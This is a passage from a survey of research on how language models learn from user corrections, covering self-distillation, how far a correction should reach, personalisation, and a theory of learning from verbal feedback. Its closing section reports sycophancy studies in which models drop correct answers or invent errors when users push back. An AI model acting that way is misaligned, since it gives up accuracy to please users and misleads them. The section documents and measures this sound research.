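Rescoring works only if the extra text changes the right probabilities. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested this on hard maths problems with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. In one version, the model rescored its answer after seeing a reference solution. In another, it saw a larger model's step-by-step critique of its answer, which repeated the correct steps and replaced the first wrong one. A third version learned only from whether the final answer was right.

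Average accuracy was 35.8% with the critique, 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with the right-or-wrong reward. Each version made 12 attempts at each of 30 test problems, so the critique's lead over the reference solution is 19 of 360 answers. The researchers also picked each version's best result during training, which makes all three look better than they would in normal use.

The token signals help explain the difference. The reference solution was correct but used different wording and steps, so it penalised tokens throughout the model's answer, even when the answer was right. The matched critique concentrated the penalties just after the error. Small changes to the critique undid this. If the critic said a step was correct without repeating it, the model penalised its own correct tokens. If the critic quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the model reinforced the mistake,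 probably because language models tend to copy recent text.

Ordinary follow-ups are very different from these critiques. "I said YES or NO only" works well because the answer is short and the complaint can refer to only one thing. "That's wrong" after a page of reasoning barely indicates which step to change. The rescoring prompt also leaves out the original answer, so the model rescores each token with access only to the tokens before it. If a user objects to how an essay ends, the model has to rescore the opening without access to that ending.

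One remedy is to rewrite the feedback before using it, as *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) does for assistants that carry out tasks in several steps. In its example, an assistant invents a customer's details and looks them up, and the database returns only "user not found". The system condenses what happened later into short feedback on that step, so that training penalizes the decision to look up invented details.

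### Personalisation with simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model can adapt to one person through conversation alone. A simulated user wanted concise, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 exchanges, a judge acting as that user preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original over 85% of the time. After 200 exchanges, it did so over 95% of the time, and the trained model did about as well as the original model given a full description of the user's taste. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its style.

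In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three common preferences in turn, such as fewer emojis and less empty praise, with 500 exchanges for each. It kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones.

The simulated users gave unusually good feedback. Each was a language model given a written profile and told to comment briefly on how well the answer fitted that profile, and on nothing else, so every follow-up was relevant. The same model, with the same profile, then judged the results, so the feedback and the evaluation used the same interpretation of "casual".

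Real people also want different things at different times. Jin and colleagues found WildChat users who liked step-by-step explanations in maths and quick answers to everyday questions. Fewer than one in five of the corrections that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found included anything about what was wrong, so a real user might need several hundred exchanges to give as much guidance as the simulated user gave in 50.

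## How far one correction should reach

Suppose a user asks an assistant for an email to her landlord and replies to the draft with "Make it shorter". She may mean this email, all her emails or everything the assistant writes. All three readings call for the same shorter email in the next draft, but what the system should learn from her message depends on the correction's scope, the range of future situations she means it to apply to.

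### Why the words seldom settle it

People correct the output in front of them and have little reason to think about later ones. When a user writes "make it shorter", her correction could also apply to other kinds of text, to other people who ask for the same thing, to her own requests next year, or to any combination of these.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to classify whether pieces of feedback from real chats should apply to every future user who asks the same question. The model classified 47.9% of them as applying to everyone, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, which should not apply to everyone who asks for a pasta recipe. The test did not cover whether feedback should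 apply to the same user's other requests, such as whether this user would also want a vegan soup recipe.

A system that trains on corrections can't put off deciding how far each one should reach, because training changes weights that the model uses for every answer. It can alter other answers even if no one chose which ones. If the only training example is a shortened email, nothing in the data shows whether a eulogy should be shorter too. The reach of a correction can be unclear even when the feature it refers to is clear. A driver who says "stay away from the cones" may be thinking of one narrow road, but QuickLAP would apply the new weight to every cone she passes afterwards.

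### Training on where feedback doesn't apply

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of the problem. Its method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into a training set that also covers requests the feedback should not affect. In one example, the user wants Python coding questions answered with code alone. GPT-4 lists categories of related requests, such as data structures in various languages, and for each category writes some prompts that the feedback should affect and some that it should not. The researchers add unrelated prompts from an existing collection.

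| Prompt | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | Follow the feedback |
| Near scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Answer as before |
| Out of scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Answer as before |

For each in-scope prompt, the model writes an answer and then revises it to follow the feedback, which gives a pair with a known winner. For the other prompts, the system keeps the model's original answers. Training then minimises

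$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out of scope}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near scope})$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a standard way to train a language model on pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, compared with the original model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) here trains the model on its own earlier answers. The λs set how strongly the SFT terms limit changes in the model's behaviour. When Stephan and colleagues raised the near-scope weight above 0.1, the model followed the feedback much less where it applied, and over-applied it only slightly less.

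The DPO term needs something to hold it back, because it exaggerates the correction. Stephan and colleagues show that, if training on these pairs ran to its optimum, the model would follow

$$\pi^* \;\propto\; \frac{(\pi^+)^{1/\beta}}{(\pi^-)^{(1-\beta)/\beta}}$$

where π⁻ is the original model, π⁺ is the same model when it revises with the feedback in view, and β is a setting of DPO. They used a β of 0.1, which makes the exponents 10 and 9. If the original model writes a short email 30% of the time and the revising model does so 50% of the time, the fully trained model would do so 99.95% of the time. The single pass of training they used probably stops well short of that.

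### What C3PO gained and lost

The researchers tested 100 pieces of feedback, half written by them and half by GPT-4. The "follows feedback" score, from −1 to 1, measures how much better each version followed the feedback than the original model did on prompts where the feedback applied. "Spillover" is the average size of the change, on the same measure, on prompts where the feedback didn't apply.

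| Method | Follows feedback | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitating them, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Pairs alone (DPO) | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, C3PO reduced spillover by 70% and adherence by 17%. Asking the model to reason first about whether the feedback applied halved spillover but reduced adherence by 41%. Probably no method could have reached zero spillover, because GPT-4 did most of the scoring and would sometimes score two answers from an unchanged model as different. The model given the feedback was Mistral-7B, which is small and now several generations old.

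Training on pairs alone did worst. The pairs showed which answer was better only for in-scope prompts, and the model's behaviour also changed substantially on other prompts. Clicking on the shorter of two emails leaves the scope as unclear as typing "make it shorter", but a user who types can add "when I write to my boss". Choices can still provide evidence about scope if someone designs the options to test it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has people judge answers that use the same remembered information in different ways, and trains a reward model to learn whether and how that information should affect an answer.

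C3PO's feedback was easier in one respect than "make it shorter", because it stated where it applied. A typical example is "Be more concise when emailing my boss Jared". GPT-4 was told to think of an effect and a domain and join them with a word like "when", and the step that writes in-scope prompts takes the domain as an input. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to apply feedback only where the user says it applies. "Make it shorter" doesn't include a domain, so somebody would have to supply one first.

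### Labelling each part of a message

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, look for the boundary in the original request. Their system, SLIFT, splits a user's reply into parts and asks of each whether a fully valid answer to the request could have left it out. If V(x) is the set of fully valid answers to request x, and V(x; c) is the subset that also satisfies part c, the labels are

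$$\text{Fix: } V(x;c) = V(x) \qquad\qquad \text{Spec: } \varnothing \neq V(x;c) \subsetneq V(x)$$

A Fix is something every valid answer must do. A Spec narrows the choice among valid answers. Null covers anything that gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, including vague complaints and separate requests.

Their example is a user's reply that combines a factual correction, a length limit, a kitchen analogy and a request for a poem. To fill in the details, suppose a user asked for an explanation of how computer memory works in at most 100 words. The assistant wrote 160 words and claimed that RAM keeps its contents without power. The user replies, "RAM loses everything when the power goes off, and I said 100 words. Compare it to a kitchen. Also, write me a poem about autumn."

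| Part | Could a valid answer leave it out? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| RAM loses its contents | No, the answer would be wrong | Fix |
| At most 100 words | No, the request set this limit | Fix |
| Compare it to a kitchen | Yes | Spec |
| Write a poem about autumn | It is a separate request | Null |

The length limit is a Fix only because it was in the request. If she had not set a limit, "make it shorter" would be a Spec.

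The two Fix parts change the model's default behaviour. SLIFT trains an add-on called the Generalist with the same self-distillation method that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, but gives the teacher only the Fix parts instead of whole follow-ups. A second loss term, with half the weight, keeps the Generalist close to the original model.

The kitchen analogy goes to a second add-on, the Specialist, which reads each request together with the Generalist's answer. It outputs either KEEP, which leaves the answer alone, or APPLY with a short instruction, which the Generalist carries out in one revision. To create the Specialist's training examples, the original model uses the Spec parts to choose the output that would have been right. It may choose APPLY only if something in the request or the answer makes the refinement relevant. If the user had mentioned that the explanation was for her ten-year-old,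 an analogy would probably qualify. Her later request for one doesn't count. The poem has no effect on training.

Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the parts in real conversations as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. A stronger model checked 500 parts with each label and agreed with 83% to 85% of the labels. It classed 44 of the 500 Fix parts as optional, so around 9% of what SLIFT builds into the default may be a matter of taste.

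### Results for SLIFT

Li and colleagues trained models on two sources. MemoryBench uses simulated users and tests the model on new requests of the same kinds. WildFB contains real feedback from WildChat, and they tested the models trained on it with IFEval, which measures instruction-following, and AlpacaEval, which measures general answer quality. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | MemoryBench | IFEval (WildFB) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (WildFB) |
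|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 82.6 | 44.5 |
| Imitating revised answers | 48.6 | 81.8 | 43.4 |
| Pairs of original and revised answers (DPO) | 47.8 | 82.0 | 43.8 |
| Self-distillation on whole follow-ups | 49.6 | 79.8 | 41.8 |
| SLIFT | 55.9 | 86.4 | 47.7 |

SLIFT also led with a second model, Ministral3-14B, though its margins on MemoryBench were smaller. Four systems that stored past conversations in an external memory scored below the untrained model on MemoryBench. SLIFT made almost no difference on a knowledge test.

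The baselines may have performed worse here than they can. Self-distillation on whole follow-ups lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score here, but it raised the same model's score in Kleine Buening and colleagues' own experiments. Differences in the data or training settings could explain this, so the size of SLIFT's lead is uncertain.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time.

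| Version | MemoryBench | IFEval (WildFB) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (WildFB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SLIFT | 55.9 | 86.4 | 47.7 |
| One label for the whole message | 53.0 | 83.8 | 45.5 |
| Labels chosen without seeing the request | 51.1 | 83.0 | 44.3 |
| Spec parts discarded | 51.9 | 84.4 | 47.0 |
| Spec parts trained into the default | 52.3 | 82.9 | 44.6 |
| Specialist trained without KEEP examples | 51.2 | 72.2 | 46.4 |

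Discarding the Spec parts would have been better on AlpacaEval, where training them into the default removed nearly all the gain. Training on them was slightly better on MemoryBench, and the two options were about equal with Ministral3-14B. The case against turning optional wishes into defaults is therefore weaker here than the design suggests. The harm from leaving out the KEEP examples, which show when to leave an answer alone, is much clearer. With a Specialist trained without them, the IFEval score fell more than ten points below the untrained model's.

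On every test, the full Specialist led to changes in fewer than a fifth of Ministral3-14B's answers. Some of its benefit may come just from a second pass over the answer, since Scheurer and colleagues found that a model could improve its summaries by rewriting them without any critique. Li and colleagues didn't test a second pass without the Specialist's training, compare SLIFT with C3PO, or measure spillover directly. IFEval would detect a refinement that breaks an explicit instruction, but not one that adds a kitchen analogy to an answer that was better without it.

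### A user who always wants the optional thing

Suppose a user dislikes bullet points and says so after every answer. A valid answer can contain bullet points, so SLIFT labels each complaint Spec and the default never changes. The Specialist doesn't help either, because it is instructed not to assume preferences that don't appear in the request or the answer, so the user could keep getting bullet points however often she complains. SLIFT's records contain the request, the answer and the reply but don't identify the user, so a hundred complaints by one person look the same as single complaints by a hundred people.

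That is defensible for a model that millions of people share, since many of them like bullet points, but for her it is a failure. Short of saying "always", repeating herself is the best evidence she can give that she wants the correction applied broadly.

Giving each user a separate memory helps, but also separating memories by assistant can help more. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) sort what assistants learn into four stores: one user with one assistant, one user with any assistant, one assistant with any user, and everybody. Simulated users stated preferences about documents, such as a date format, in the first round only. In later rounds, assistants with all four stores followed up to 90% of these preferences. Assistants with a single store for everybody followed 11%, the same as with no memory. Those with one store per user followed only 37%, probably because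 the users could want different things from different assistants.

Even a perfect record of a user's preferences doesn't show which tasks they apply to. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each test keeps the preference and the request the same but changes the situation, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. In one test, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. If she has enough credit on her wristband, she should get the pour-over. If she can afford only coffee from the self-serve urn, she should get that, but Claude Opus 5 told her to skip it and have coffee at another shop later.

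The models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs, and got both answers right in only 4% to 18%. These figures leave out answers that offered one option for each case, some of which a user might have found sensible. The models did better when choosing among four written replies, with both choices right in 24% to 66% of pairs. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchPreS* that the models that adhered to preferences most strongly also over-applied them more, so following preferences more faithfully doesn't solve the problem.

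### Asking the user

When the scope of a correction is unclear, a system can choose the narrowest reading. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns corrections to AI agents into written rules with conditions and exceptions, but a correction whose scope stays unresolved does not become an active rule. "Make it shorter" would then probably affect only the current email, and the user would have to repeat it next time. In tests with simulated users, agents using TellOnce broke the users' preferences less often than agents using any rival memory system. Showing the agent only the rules relevant to each task, instead of every rule, reduced violations by only 1 to 5 percentage points. On one of the two benchmarks, checking the agent's work against the rules helped much more.

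The system could also ask, "Just this email, or all of them?" PUMICE, a phone assistant described in *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (2019), waits to ask this kind of question until a new case comes up. Suppose a user has taught it that "hot" means above 85 degrees Fahrenheit, for a rule about ordering iced coffee. If she later says "if the oven is hot, start the cook timer", it asks whether "hot" means the same thing here. Waiting makes sense because she has a concrete case to judge and never has to answer questions about cases that don't come up. But the evaluation had only ten participants and no comparison system, so it doesn't show how much the question helped.

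*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) offers better evidence about asking users questions, though not specifically about scope. Agents that could ask before acting made fewer mistakes when they first worked with a user. When the user's preferences later changed, agents that could ask but received no corrections after acting rarely asked, because they no longer detected any ambiguity, and they kept making the same mistakes. Agents that also received corrections recovered quickly. An assistant that has wrongly recorded "make it shorter" as a preference for all emails could get stuck in the same way, because it would detect no ambiguity to ask about.

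## A proof of when feedback in words beats a score

The chat tests for *OpenClaw-RL* showed that feedback in words doesn't always teach a system faster than scores do. In *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically when it should. They compare words with a score for each output rather than with choices between two outputs, so only part of the result applies to pairwise preferences.

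### An agent that never sees its reward

In the proof's setup, an agent takes an action, such as writing a summary or recommending a film, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 that it never sees. It receives feedback in words instead and tries again. Its regret is the total reward it has missed by not taking the best action every time. If the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, the agent is learning.

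The agent starts with a set of written hypotheses about what the user wants, such as "she likes fantasy films from this century." Each hypothesis must determine the reward of every action and the feedback that action would receive. The agent can work out the rewards from the text, but it doesn't have to predict the feedback word for word.

A hypothesis verifier, which can be a language model, checks whether a guess about the world fits what the user said. It takes an action, the feedback on it and a hypothesis, and returns a loss of 0 if the hypothesis fits the feedback and up to 1 if it doesn't. Suppose a user says that a summary leaves out the main character's motivation. The loss is 0 for the hypothesis that the user wants motivation covered, and higher for the hypothesis that the user cares only about length.

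### How long rewards can stay unpredictable

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of informative tries an agent may need before it can predict the reward of any further action. "Transfer" refers to the step from feedback to rewards. The measure extends the older eluder dimension, which covers agents that learn about rewards by observing them.

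The formal definition begins with a test of whether earlier tries settle the reward of a new action. An action a is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if, for every pair of hypotheses η and η′,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o \sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\big[\ell(a_i, o, \eta)\big] - \ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big) \le \epsilon^2 \quad \text{implies} \quad |r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)| \le \epsilon$$

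Here f_η′(aᵢ) is the feedback that would follow action aᵢ if η′ were true, ℓ is the verifier's loss, and r is the reward under each hypothesis. The term ℓ^min is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves on that feedback, and subtracting it allows for noise. In words, if η fits the feedback on the earlier actions about as well as the true hypothesis does, it must also predict nearly the right reward for a.

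The ε-transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which every action fails this test against the ones before it, for some tolerance of at least ε. At each step of such a sequence, two hypotheses still fit everything the user has said but predict different rewards for the next action.

### Finding a solution with five steps

Xu and colleagues illustrate the measure with a hidden solution to a maths problem that has L steps and S options for each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. A five-digit secret code works the same way. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible codes, so finding the right one takes 16.6 bits.

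| Feedback on each try | Growth of the dimension | With S = 10 and L = 5 | Information in the first reply (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 | 0.0002 bits |
| Where the first error is | S × L | 50 | 0.5 bits |
| Where the first error is, and the right step | L | 5 | 3.7 bits |
| The whole solution | Constant | 1 | 16.6 bits |

The figures in the third column are orders of growth, not exact counts of tries. For the code, an agent that learns the position of the first wrong digit needs at most 46 tries, because each failure rules out one digit at that position. If it also learns the right digit, it needs at most six. The differences grow with the length of the problem, and with ten positions the first three figures become 10 billion, 100 and 10.

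Much of the gain comes from what the critic implies. If she says that the third digit is the first wrong one, the agent also learns that the first two are right. The agent can rely on this only if she always reports the first error. If she mentions whichever error she notices, the agent may keep two wrong digits.

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of learning with a dimension. They prove that, by this measure, learning from words is no harder than learning from rewards if the feedback contains the reward information. Feedback meets this condition if, whenever two hypotheses predict different rewards for an action, the verifier can tell them apart from the feedback on that action. Uninformative words have no advantage, and random text makes the dimension infinite.

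The dimension can also overstate how hard a problem is. If the feedback always names the best action but the other actions could have any rewards, the agent can never predict those rewards, so the dimension has no limit. The agent can still choose the best action by following the feedback. So although a small dimension guarantees fast learning, learning can also be fast when the dimension is large.

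### HELiX

To show that an agent can take advantage of a small dimension, Xu and colleagues designed an algorithm called HELiX. It starts with a random action and then repeats three steps:

1. It removes every hypothesis whose average verifier loss is clearly above the lowest.
2. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it picks the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under it.

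The third step is useful even when the hypothesis is wrong. Either the agent earns the high reward, or the feedback helps to eliminate the hypothesis. After T rounds, the regret is at most

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \tilde{O}\Big(T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}\Big)$$

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. The Õ hides constants and slowly growing factors. Since T has an exponent below 1, the average regret per round falls towards zero, although 16 times as many rounds are needed to halve the limit. With some kinds of verifier loss, such as a squared error, the exponent improves to 1/2 and four times as many rounds are enough.

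The limit is very loose for small problems. Regret can't exceed T, because the agent can lose at most 1 per round. For the code with corrected errors, d is 5 and N is 100,000, so even ignoring the hidden constants, the limit only drops below T after about 290 rounds, while the agent could have found the code in six. The theorem is better evidence of how difficulty grows than of how many messages a real user would have to write.

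The researchers tested a version of HELiX that uses a language model for each part. The model writes several hypotheses with an action for each, then scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action scores highest under every hypothesis, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest score under any single hypothesis. The best-performing version breaks ties by how much better each action scores than random actions.

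Xu and colleagues tested HELiX with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. In Battleship, the agent had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships, and it saw what each shot had hit. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares, using the numbers that show how many mines are nearby. The best version of HELiX clearly outscored a simple agent that wrote one hypothesis and acted on it immediately. With three hypotheses per turn, HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the simple agent in both games.

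These experiments show that a system can make better use of feedback by considering several explanations. They don't test the claim that feedback in words can beat a score, because every agent received the same feedback. The feedback also came from the rules of a game, not a person.

### What the proof assumes

The agent's set of hypotheses has to include the true one. If it doesn't, HELiX ends up with whichever wrong hypothesis fits best, and it may stop exploring because all the remaining hypotheses agree. The car in *QuickLAP* had a similar problem with drivers who asked for the right-hand lane. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2026), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, studied a related kind of learning from explained mistakes. They found that a dimension that determines the number of mistakes when the truth is in the set does not determine it when the truth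 is missing, and doesn't even determine whether regret per round will approach zero.

The agent also has to know what reward each hypothesis implies. If its estimates are off by up to δ, the bound on regret rises by about 2δ in every round, and more feedback can't remove this error.

The agent must also be able to interpret the feedback, which it does using the verifier. Occasional misreadings do little harm if they average out. If the verifier's average loss for the truth exceeds the lowest possible loss by Δ, the limit rises by an amount proportional to √Δ per round. Even a small Δ can therefore raise the limit substantially. If Δ is 0.01, √Δ is 0.1, or a tenth of the maximum reward, before any constants.

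*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) shows one way to limit the damage from misreadings. Its system, TRACE, finds films by working out a user's requirements, such as the decade. When a remark seems to name a requirement, TRACE recommends several lists of films that meet it, and adopts the requirement only if none of the replies contradicts it. When the researchers gave each extracted requirement a 50% chance of being replaced with a wrong one, TRACE's success rate fell from 90% to 60%. The best system that adopted requirements as soon as it extracted them fell from 23% to 8%, so it did badly even without the added errors.

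TRACE still depends on recognising contradictions. A version that learned only from contradictions found a suitable list at some point in 57% of searches when fixed rules detected the contradictions, but in only 21% when a language model detected them.

Finally, the feedback has to be unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other on average. Random slips are harmless in the long run, but systematic ones can make HELiX reject the truth. If a shopper always says "smaller" when she means "narrower", the hypothesis that she wants a smaller shoe will fit her remarks better than the true one, so HELiX will eventually discard the true one and never restore it. More feedback from her only makes this more certain. Real corrections can be biased in many other ways.

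The researchers tested one consequence of this assumption in ten Battleship games by checking whether the true hypothesis was among the candidates at each step. It was there about 96% of the time. This result is encouraging for a game where every hit is reported correctly, but it is weak evidence that the assumption holds for people.

Keeping pairwise choices alongside feedback in words may limit the harm from misleading feedback. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) describes a system that helps users find a suitable language model through comparisons and remarks. In its analysis, an informative remark lowers the upper bound on regret by one unit, and a misleading remark raises it by at most one.

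### From a score to a choice

The exponential gap in the code example comes as much from the all-or-nothing score as from the words. If the score instead counted the correct digits, an agent could find the code in roughly 40 tries by changing one digit at a time and watching the score. That is about as good as being told where the first error is.

The same is true of choices. Suppose the system shows a user two codes, and she picks the better one or says they are equally good. The number of choices the system needs depends on the criterion she uses to compare the codes.

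| What her choice depends on | Most choices needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole code is right | 50,000 |
| How many digits are right | 25 |
| How close the digits are to the right ones | 20 |

In the first case, nearly every pair is a tie, so a choice provides almost no information. In the second, the system tests two digits at a time by showing codes that differ only in one position, which takes up to five choices per position. In the third, each choice can roughly halve the remaining options for a digit, so four choices per position are enough.

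Xu and colleagues' result carries over to the case in the first row, where a user's choices depend only on the reward. The exact rewards of two options then determine how likely she is to choose each one, so her choices can't contain more information than the rewards. When learning from rewards alone takes exponentially many tries, learning from her choices does too, and learning from informative words still takes exponentially fewer.

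The other rows show where it doesn't. People can usually tell which of two failures is closer to what they want, so a choice can carry up to one bit, more than the half a bit in the first reply about where the error is. Finding the code for certain takes at least 17 two-way choices, compared with six tries when errors are corrected. In general, a correction that supplies one of S options carries about log₂ S bits, so a system that asks ideal questions could replace it with about log₂ S choices. For ten digits, that is three or four choices per correction, so words have a real advantage, but not an exponential one.

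Xu and colleagues' measure can't show whether feedback in words is better than choices between two options. Their framework includes pairwise preferences, but the guarantee that feedback is no harder to learn from than rewards doesn't cover them. Choices never reveal the absolute level of the rewards, so two hypotheses can fit every choice and still predict different rewards. If the agent's set of hypotheses contains such pairs, the dimension is infinite, even though the agent may easily find the option the user likes best.

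More usefully, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show how choices can stand in for scores. Their system keeps one output as a reference. When the reward of a new output is uncertain, the system has people compare the two many times and converts the share of wins into a difference in reward, for instance with the Bradley–Terry model. The number of questions grows with the square of the eluder dimension, so replacing scores with choices requires more questions, but not exponentially more.

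This method needs people to be inconsistent in a known way. If a user always picks the better option, her choices don't show whether it is better by one point or ten. For example, if she always prefers A to B and B to C, we can't tell whether she would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C. Wang and colleagues prove that in such cases the best policy can be impossible to identify. In practice, a person who sees the same pair again may also repeat her earlier answer.

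A choice can be more informative than a rating. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) analyses users who like nearly everything. If two shoes have rewards of 5 and 6, the S-shaped curve predicts a thumbs-up 99.3% of the time for the first and 99.8% for the second, so the ratings hardly separate them. But a user choosing between the two picks the better shoe 73% of the time. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which every quality label is positive and only the choices help.

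*Feedback Descent* (2025) includes an idealised analysis comparing feedback in words with choices. With advice about which way to change an output, the number of steps does not grow with the number of things to get right. With choices alone, the search slows exponentially as that number grows. Lee, Boen and Finn describe this as motivation and not as a guarantee for real text. The slowdown also depends on how the search picks its candidates, since a search using well-chosen pairs found the five-digit code in 20 or 25 choices.

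On four tasks that involved writing prompts for a language model, their method beat reinforcement learning from scores by 3 to 21 percentage points with the same number of attempts. This is encouraging for feedback in words, but their method edited the prompts while reinforcement learning changed the model itself, so the words may not explain the whole difference.

The theory behind TRACE covers another kind of one-bit answer, in which the system tests a possible requirement and learns only whether the user's reply contradicts it. With H possible requirements, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to H. If replies also name missing requirements, the number grows with K/p, where K is the number of true requirements and p is the chance that an informative reply names a missing one. For example, with 60 possible requirements, three true ones and a p of 0.5, H is 60 and K/p is 6.

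Li and colleagues tested this in the code-breaking game Mastermind, with three positions and up to 20 colours.

| Possible requirements | Tests with contradictions only | Tests with named requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.1 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 6.8 |
| 60 | 50.8 | 18.1 |

With 60 possibilities, the system that learned only from contradictions found the code in 74% of games, compared with 99% when replies named requirements. Naming requirements helped throughout, but the number of tests still rose with the number of possibilities, which the simple formula doesn't predict. The guarantee for named requirements applies only if every wrong candidate conflicts with what the user wants. That holds for the colour of a peg, but a shopper who asks for a formal shoe may be equally happy with or without laces.

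## When the correction is wrong

Suppose an assistant gets 80% of factual questions right, and its users challenge 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they challenge 8 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so a challenged answer is right 40% of the time. If less careful users challenge 50% of the right answers, they challenge 40 right ones and 12 wrong ones, and a challenged answer is right about 77% of the time. The assistant should doubt itself after a challenge from the first group, but hardly at all after one from the second. Bayes' rule gives the same results in terms of odds:

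$$\text{odds of being right after a challenge} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{challenge} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{challenge} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The odds start at 4 to 1. The careful users multiply them by 10/60 and the others by 50/60.

Even a challenge from a careful user doesn't show which answer is right. Suppose a question has four options, and after the challenge the original answer has a 40% chance of being right. If the other three are equally likely, each has a 20% chance, so the original answer is still the best guess.

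This calculation applies to facts, not to preferences, because users are the authority on what they want. But one message often contains both. Suppose a user replies to a draft email to her landlord, "Make it shorter, and tell him he has 14 days to return my deposit." If the law allows him 30 days, the assistant should shorten the email but question the deadline. If she corrects the date she moved out, the assistant should normally believe her, because she is in a better position to know.

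Researchers call excessive deference to users sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added wrong suggestions to questions that four recent models could answer. The models adopted a suggestion more often when told that its source had been right more often in the past, as Bayes' rule requires. But they also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Telling the models that the user would never see the answer made little difference, so trying to please the user probably isn't the main cause.

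### Students who doubt correct work

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, frameworks of straight bars like those in bridges. Each model saw a correct worked solution and a message from a simulated student who insisted the solution was wrong. The student said her friends, her professor and the textbook's answer key all disagreed with it. She asked the model to find the mistake and not just tell her the work looked right.

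The models upheld the correct work between 46.5% and 98.5% of the time. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Solved the problem itself | Upheld the student's correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

Lack of skill explains only some of the failures. Even on problems they had solved themselves, models rejected the student's correct solution in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model.

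The student's message was unusually strong because it cited a professor and an answer key, which would be good evidence if she was telling the truth. A model that couldn't check the calculation would have reason to yield. She also asked the models to find a mistake, so a model that invented one was following her instructions at the expense of the facts. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't test how the models judged correct work when asked neutrally, so some rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault.

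### Whether a bare challenge repairs anything

A model that never gave in to users would do well on that test but would also keep all its mistakes. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured both effects and separated the effect of challenging the model's answer from the effect of supplying another one. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. It then received one of several follow-ups.

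| Follow-up | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |
| The correct answer | 10 | 57 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 77 | 1 |

The empty challenge cut the model's accuracy from 59.5% to 30%. When the user supplied an answer, the model usually adopted it, right or wrong. After one request to answer again, 81 errors remained. Further requests fixed two of them and a new chat fixed none, while supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%.

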